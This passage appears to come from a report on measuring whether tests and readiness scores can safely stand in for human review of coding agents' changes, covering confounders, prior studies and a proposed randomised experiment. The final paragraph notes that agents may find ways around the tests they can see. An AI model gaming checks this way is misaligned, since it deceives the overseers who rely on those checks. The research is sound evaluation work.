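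This shows that agents can do valuable security work without supervision when other people have prepared a way to judge it. It is unclear how much the preparation helped, because the same systems did not attempt similar work that was harder to check. Most teams also lack a list of the faults in their code. The shop could use such systems to look for security flaws, but they would not reveal that the manager wanted 20 euros off instead of 20 percent.

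### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose someone compares many companies and finds that agents' changes need fewer fixes in well-tested codebases. The tests might be responsible, but well-tested projects differ in other ways:

- **Better staff.** Skilled developers write good tests, but they also write clearer code and give agents better instructions, so the agents make fewer faults to begin with.
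- **Clearer tasks.** A request that is easy to test is usually precise, which also makes it easier to carry out.
- **Stricter reviewers.** Reviewers catch faults that the tests missed, and the comparison credits the tests with those catches.

The effect of strict reviewers matters most for a gate that waives human review. A codebase may have few escaped faults only because people have been reading every change. If the team waives review because of that record, the record no longer predicts how many faults will escape.

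The bias can also go the other way. Suppose agents make 100 faults in each of two codebases, and the better-tested one also has more users to notice mistakes:

| | Strong checks, many users | Weak checks, few users |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the checks catch | 80 | 50 |
| Faults that escape | 20 | 50 |
| Share of escaped faults that someone notices | 90% | 30% |
| Later fixes | 18 | 15 |

The strong checks let through fewer than half as many faults, but the codebase has more recorded fixes. A study that used fixes as its outcome would wrongly find the checks useless.

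Researchers can adjust for the differences between projects that they can measure, but much of the variation remains unexplained. Russo found that differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve, even after adjusting for the request, the agent, and the project's popularity, language, activity, size and age. Resolution times also varied more between projects for agents' requests than for people's, and adjusting for team size and use of continuous integration did not remove this gap. The effects of some measures are also hard to separate. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, points out that popular projects may also be larger, so an apparent effect of popularity could be due to size, or the reverse.

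Ehsani and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues, Russo, Kraishan, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues all used AIDev, a collection containing agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Agreement between their findings is therefore not independent confirmation, and the agents they studied are more than a year old.

### Whether anyone has tested readiness scores

No published study appears to have compared readiness scores with the faults that agents later introduced. The closest study is *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), which graded projects by how they set up their AI tools. After projects adopted coding agents, code complexity rose by 52.7 percent at the lowest level and 26.7 percent at the higher levels, while warnings from automated code analysis rose by 24.1 and 14.0 percent, respectively.

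This suggests that some preparation may help, but that score measures how a project configures its AI tools rather than how strong its tests or types are. Complexity and warnings are also not the same as faults. The top level did not do best on every measure. Duplicated code rose by 31.4 percent there, perhaps because those projects used agents most heavily.

Factory and other vendors could run a more useful test by recording each repository's score before agents start work, then having engineers audit a random sample of the changes that pass every check. If the score did not predict the share of faulty changes better than coverage alone, a team would have little reason to use the rest of the score in a gate.

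### A study that could settle it

A randomised experiment would deal with most of these problems. The shop's team could divide its code into modules and add one kind of check, such as tests that detect surviving mutants, to a randomly chosen half. The same agent would work on both halves. The team would write the tasks before choosing the modules, so that nobody could give easier tasks to the better-checked code.

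People would still review every change before it went live, to protect customers, but researchers would record whether the change had passed the automated checks before anyone read it. Auditors would then examine the agent's original version without knowing which group the module was in. A change would count as an escape if it passed every check but the auditors found a fault in it.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the added checks reduced the escape rate from 5 to 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, the team would need about 590 changes in each group. Changes to the same module tend to resemble each other, which raises the number by this factor:

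1 + (changes per module − 1) × correlation within modules

With 20 changes per module and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group would need about 1,150 changes in 58 modules. At 150 euros per audit, auditing both groups would cost about 345,000 euros. If auditors noticed only 60 percent of the faults, the experiment would need about 70 percent more changes. The shop couldn't afford this, but a group of companies or a vendor could.

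Researchers could save effort by starting with copies of a codebase. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) creates pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in how clean their code is. Agents tidy or degrade one copy, and the researchers reject any edit that breaks the tests. A similar experiment could remove tests or types from one copy, give agents the same tasks in both, and use the removed tests to find some of the faults in the agents' work. Auditors would still have to look for faults that the full set of tests misses.

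The experiment should continue for several months and let the agents write tests as they normally would, because agents respond to the checks they can see, either by correcting mistakes or by finding ways around the tests. Running finished changes through both sets of checks would show which faults the extra checks catch, but not how agents respond to those checks. If the difference between the groups shrank over those months, the added checks might be losing their value as the agents adapted to them.
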